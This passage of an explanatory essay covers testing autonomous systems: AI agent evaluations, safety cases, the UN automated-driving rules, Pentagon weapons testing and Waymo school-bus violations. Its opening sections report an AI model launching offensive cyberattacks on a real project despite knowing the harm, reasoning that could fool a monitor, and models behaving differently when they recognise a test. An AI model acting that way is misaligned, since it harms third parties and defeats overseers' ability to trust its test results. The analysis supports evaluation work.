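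The invalid reasoning can also distort scoring. The Indian Express reports that one of Anthropic's AI monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look justified. A judge model can make the same mistake, so testers should have it assess the agent's actions separately from the reasons the agent gave.

Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that reached that point, so the overall rate also depends on how often runs reach it, as in subset simulation. The replay doesn't show whether the other models would have reached that point by themselves, because Mythos 5 had taken the earlier steps. Anthropic also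 edited the transcript of another cybersecurity incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out similar attacks in simulation, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the decrease came from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

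### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the survey vehicle's planner, a language model can infer from details of its surroundings that it is being tested, and may act differently as a result. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Mythos 5.2 showed signs of it when it expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

A model may say it suspects a test without acting on that suspicion. In a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, an investigator with access to the model's internal signals looked for cases where recognising a test shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a test result for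 the effect without knowing both.

Let t be the violation rate in runs that the model treats as a test, and u the rate in all other runs. If the model recognises a share a of the test runs, and mistakes a share b of real tasks for tests, then

rate in tests = a × t + (1 − a) × u,

rate in real use = b × t + (1 − b) × u.

The difference between the two rates is (a − b) × (t − u). It is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if the suspicion doesn't change what it does. Otherwise it can be large. Suppose a is 96%, b is 10%, and the model breaks the rule in 1% of the runs it doesn't suspect are tests and in none of the others. The violation rate will be 0.04% in the tests and 0.9% in real use, more than 20 times as high.

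A record without violations is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 test runs without a violation put an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate. If the model recognised 96% of those runs as tests, only 120 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the limit on its violation rate then is 3/120, or 2.5%. This assumes that testers can identify those 120 runs, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

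Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, even though they mentioned being tested more often in the test. The study compared how six models acted in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar decisions from real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

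Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% in runs where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% in runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In the last group, the model presumably mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tested directly whether the model's belief about the purpose caused the difference. Telling the agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it.

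This makes t in the formula an average of very different rates, one for each purpose the model might guess. It also means that testers can't show that recognition is harmless by announcing a test and finding no change. The study covers six models from one company, and Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, it complicates the advice from Järviniemi and colleagues. A violation in a recognised test shows that the model can break the rule, but the rate of violations may be higher or lower than in real use.

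### More realistic scenarios and records of real use

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. The clues OpenAI lists include artificial data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. It also warns that newer models may easily recognise an environment that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Builders can overlook clues. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures the institute had taken beforehand.

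Testers can also build scenarios from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes anonymised conversations with a recent model, keeps the opening of each and lets the new model continue. The scenarios therefore follow the recent model's operational distribution, though people may give the new model different tasks. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the original files and the recorded responses. It has to make up a response whenever the new agent does something the old one didn't, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation.

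People outside OpenAI don't have its records of real use. To test whether public conversations could be used instead, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 of them. A judge model graded the replies in 19 categories, and OpenAI compared the results with its estimates from real use. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal today's failures, because people now use AI differently.

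The third approach is to measure the gap between test results and records of what the model does at work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. The comparison needs a model already in use, if only inside the company, and the records are also incomplete. Monitors miss some violations, and safeguards that block an action hide what the agent would have done next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear.

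OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The survey company could therefore use such a test to choose between two chart agents, but not to predict how often the chosen agent will delete a cable.

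## Approval decisions and violations found after deployment

An official must decide whether an autonomous system may go into service. For the survey vehicle, the official receives the results of simulated missions and sea trials, and a list of what has not been tested. Engineers connect these in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

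### A safety case for the cable rule

A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the survey company claims that the vehicle will break the cable rule on fewer than one mission in 1,000. The company calculates an upper bound on the rate at sea by adding the violation rate in simulation to the rate of violations that the simulator misses.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
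|---|---|---|
| The test oracle detects every violation | Correct verdicts on made-up recordings, including 500 m, 480 m and an empty file | Nobody has tried a recording with a gap in the middle |
| The vehicle rarely breaks the rule in simulation | 3,000 missions without a violation, so a rate below 0.1% | The mix of currents comes from tide records for a neighbouring region |
| The simulator rarely misses a violation | 30 sea trials without a missed violation, so a rate below 10% | Every trial took place in a current below 0.3 m/s |
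| The vehicle in service will be the one the team tested | Matching version records | Operators can load a new chart without repeating any test |

The two rates add up to 10.1%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the total. The evidence therefore supports a claim of about one mission in ten, not one in 1,000. An official who saw only the line about 3,000 clean missions could easily miss this.

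The official can ask for more sea trials or approve a narrower use. Allowing surveys only in currents below 0.3 m/s would exclude the conditions that the trials left out. The first approval could also be limited to 20 missions, with a ship that tracks the vehicle by sound and can signal it to turn away. The case for this approval would depend partly on the ship, because without it the 20 missions would include two violations on average if the true violation rate were as high as 10%.

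Nobody knows how often an operator will load a chart that is missing a cable, and none of the simulated missions used such a chart. But because the company recorded this doubt, the official can set a condition, such as automatically comparing every new chart with the old one.

People who already believe a system is safe tend to write poor safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who compiled it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, similarly warned the US road safety regulator that without independent evaluation, a safety case for automated cars could become "a documentation exercise".

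### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

That comment concerned one of two sets of rules that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved on 24 June 2026. Both require a safety case for vehicles that do all the driving within their operational design domain, from Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they have the same technical basis but different legal effects:

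| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Participants include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which accept one another's approvals | A template that each country may put into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The authority that approves vehicle types | An assessor whom the country designates |

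UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but Regulation 185 cannot do so before late January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the treaty's members that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The United States has no duty to adopt the other text, a global technical regulation. A country that finds it cannot use such a regulation gives the forum its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

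Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also have a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). An authority therefore judges whether the manufacturer's own tests support its claims, rather than simply putting every car through the same course and counting the failures. It may also require audits or further tests, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

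The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages of Regulation 185 on how much evidence is enough. Tests must give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and the safety case must state the method, metrics and targets the manufacturer used to judge that coverage was reasonable. Authorities assess the combined coverage of all three kinds of test. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor.

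Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". The passages it quotes support a weaker claim. They count real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence, but a manufacturer has to explain which situations its miles included.

Combining simulation, track and road tests can hide a weakness. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 1,000 drives in fog and makes none on a track or a road. Fog then counts as covered, although nobody has checked the simulator against real fog. Regulators have tried to address this by requiring virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, for which ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a scheme. A June 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also make manufacturers document each simulator's scope and limitations. In the fog example, an authority could compare the two documents and ask for track tests.

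"Reasonable" is not defined by a number, so one manufacturer could aim for ten tests of each type of situation and another for a hundred. Countries that apply Regulation 185 accept one another's approvals, so a lenient reading by one authority could affect roads elsewhere. The forum is preparing a guidance document to make interpretations more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the document's possible adoption date, a month or more after the regulation could enter into force. The draft introduces no new obligations, so authorities will still have to use their judgement.

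The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, also told NHTSA that several new concepts and definitions in the draft were too vague. A small dispute in May 2026 shows how hard it is to make such definitions precise. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Other experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Anyone writing a test oracle for "never hit another road user" would have to decide which animals, if any, count as road users.

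The flexible approach still makes sense because manufacturers know in advance what their cars have to pass on a fixed test course, and a car can do well on the course but badly elsewhere. Flexible rules suit a method that has to keep adding scenarios, provided the authority has enough staff and expertise to challenge a manufacturer's choices.

### Does approval move the test onto the road?

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that these rules never resolve the uncertainty about how such vehicles will behave. He says the rules limit where a vehicle may drive and test its overall behaviour instead of its inner mechanisms. They also rely increasingly on road tests and on surveillance after sale, so the boundary between testing and use disappears. In his view, this makes members of the public subjects of an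 experiment that continues as long as the vehicles are on the road.

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) states that automated driving systems are too complex for the regulation's tests to be enough by themselves, so authorities also need the manufacturer's documentation and data from vehicles in use. On this view, monitoring adds evidence that no test before approval could supply.

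Eriksson is right that uncertainty remains, but stricter testing before approval could not remove it. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles for a comparison with human death rates, and other people would be on those roads even if the driving took place before approval. His criticism is stronger as an argument about consent and control. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part, and continued monitoring protects them only if somebody has the power and information to stop the vehicles when the results are bad.

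Regulators can at least limit how many people an undiscovered fault affects by approving a small fleet first. If a car breaks a rule once in 100,000 miles, a trial fleet that drives 50,000 miles a week will break it about once a fortnight. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did earlier in 2026, will break it 40 times a week. Starting small gives engineers time to find the fault while it still causes few violations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by FIA, which represents motoring organisations, similarly describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

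### US policy on testing autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon's ordinary conditions include an enemy trying to make it fail, so armed forces can't start with a small fleet in those conditions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, therefore requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts of a system work together.

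Some of the directive's requirements are prohibitions that a test oracle could check. For example, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before it continues. A tester can draw the permitted area on a map, run a scenario in which the target leaves it, and fail any run in which the weapon follows the target without asking.

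The directive also requires testers to repeat earlier tests after a software change to make sure that the safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. They must identify and test any new operating states, such as a new search mode. This is easier for conventional software than for a learned planner, because retraining may change the planner's behaviour without producing a new listed state.

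Under a US Defense Department directive, senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types, including certain weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive calls for designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but it sets no maximum probability of failure, so the reviewers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

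In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that emphasises speed. Under the strategy, the latest AI models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, and officials should remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification. The strategy covers military AI in general, most of which is not in weapons. But a 30-day limit would strongly affect what a test could show. In that time, one computer running 100 times faster than real time could simulate 6,000 of the survey vehicle's 12-hour missions. If none had a violation, the violation rate in simulation would be below 0.05%. A hardware bench could run only 60 missions, which would raise the upper bound to 5%. More computers and benches would help, but they wouldn't add time to investigate a failure, repair it and start again.

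### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. According to its summary, the car first stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and the stop sign were not visible.

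In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November 2025. It said at least five happened after Waymo reported updating the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over the problem. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said it had finished installing by 17 November.

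Violations continued after that date. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry. Its preliminary report describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

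The incidents probably don't all have the same cause. School buses are too common for a robotaxi company to have overlooked them altogether, but Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case suggests that its tests lacked some variations. A test catalogue might include hundreds of buses seen from behind or from the opposite lane but none seen by a car leaving a driveway beside the bus.

The wording of a rule could also hide such a fault. A car that stops for a school bus and then drives around it while the stop arm is out satisfies "The car shall stop for a school bus" but violates "The car shall not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out." Public accounts of the incidents do not show which version Waymo's engineers tested. They could check by running their oracle on a recording of the Atlanta drive. If the drive passes, the rule or the oracle needs correcting.

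In the January incident, a car and a remote worker broke the rule together, so a simulation in which remote workers always answer correctly would have missed the violation. Engineers could inject wrong answers into their tests, just as they inject false sensor readings. They could also bar remote answers from overriding clear evidence of flashing lights, but then a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one would be stuck.

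The later violations show that the repair was incomplete, but not that Waymo had failed to test it. Engineers often test a repair on the recordings that revealed the fault, but software that passes all of them may still fail in variations that nobody recorded. Even a test on fresh scenarios can mislead if it is short. Suppose the old software drove past one stopped bus in 500. A repair that changed nothing would have a 13.5% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a violation.

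School bus cameras recorded many of the Austin violations, so the evidence didn't depend on the car's perception. If a car fails to notice a stop arm, it may log an ordinary drive past a parked vehicle. Monitoring in service, like a test oracle, therefore needs information from a source independent of the car.

### Construction zones and emergency scenes

Waymo cars have also driven through construction zones, and in July 2026 NHTSA wrote a letter about automated vehicles interfering with emergency services. An October 2026 NHTSA document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes work zones and interactions with emergency responders among its possible chapters. Work zones and emergency scenes temporarily change a road, and people there may direct traffic by hand in ways that contradict the signs or the car's map.

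Investigators can't tell from a video alone why a car entered a closed lane. These are checks that could separate the main explanations, with invented examples:

| Possible cause | What investigators can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenario | Whether the test catalogue contained a similar layout before the incident | No test had cones closing a lane that the map showed as open |
| Wrong simulation | Whether the simulated car also enters the lane when they recreate the scene | The simulated laser detects thin posts that the real one misses |
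| Badly stated rule | Whether the oracle fails a recording of the real drive | The rule forbids hitting cones, and the car drives between them |
| Untested repair | Which variations the new version completed before release | The repair works for cones but not for barrels |

Emergency scenes also create conflicts between rules. When an automated car doesn't know what to do, stopping is usually the cautious choice and avoids a collision, but stopping in front of a fire station can block a fire engine. The car would still pass a test that checks only for collisions. Engineers therefore need a second rule, such as "the car shall not block an emergency vehicle for more than 10 seconds", and scenarios in which the car can obey both rules only by moving.

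Tests with one automated car can also miss problems that arise when many need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests caused delays. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and 100 cars ask at once. The last car waits ten minutes, even though every car and worker does what the designers intended. To find such delays in simulation, testers have to include the remote staff and a large part of the fleet.

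### A low crash rate and repeated violations

The same fleet has an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers. This is consistent with the school bus cases, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anybody doesn't add to the crash rate. School buses are also a tiny part of city traffic, so a fleet could pass every stopped bus it met and still have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

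The average also does not represent Austin well. Austin is the city with the most reported bus violations, and a small sample of crashes there showed no advantage over human drivers.

The 19 violations in Austin don't show how often the cars broke the rule, because the count leaves out the buses for which they stopped correctly. The rate would be one in 1,000 encounters if the cars met 19,000 stopped buses, but one in 100 if they met 1,900. A fair comparison with human drivers would need the number of encounters for both groups, and cameras that caught violations by self-driving cars and human drivers equally well.

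Scanlon notes in a paper on evaluating vehicle technologies that developers are sometimes the only source of the data researchers need to track performance, so outside evaluation depends on what they release. US rules require companies to report only some of this data. NHTSA's standing order, which the agency calls a primary source of information about possible defects, requires companies to report certain crashes but doesn't cover violations without a crash.

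Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN rules are broader and require manufacturers to tell authorities about critical and significant occurrences in service. It may depend on how authorities set the thresholds, which the draft guidance also discusses, whether this includes a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. For a negative requirement, the most useful report would give the number of violations, the number of situations in which the vehicle could have broken the rule, and the software version involved. An authority could then compare violation rates before and after a repair and withdraw or restrict the approval if the repair had not worked.
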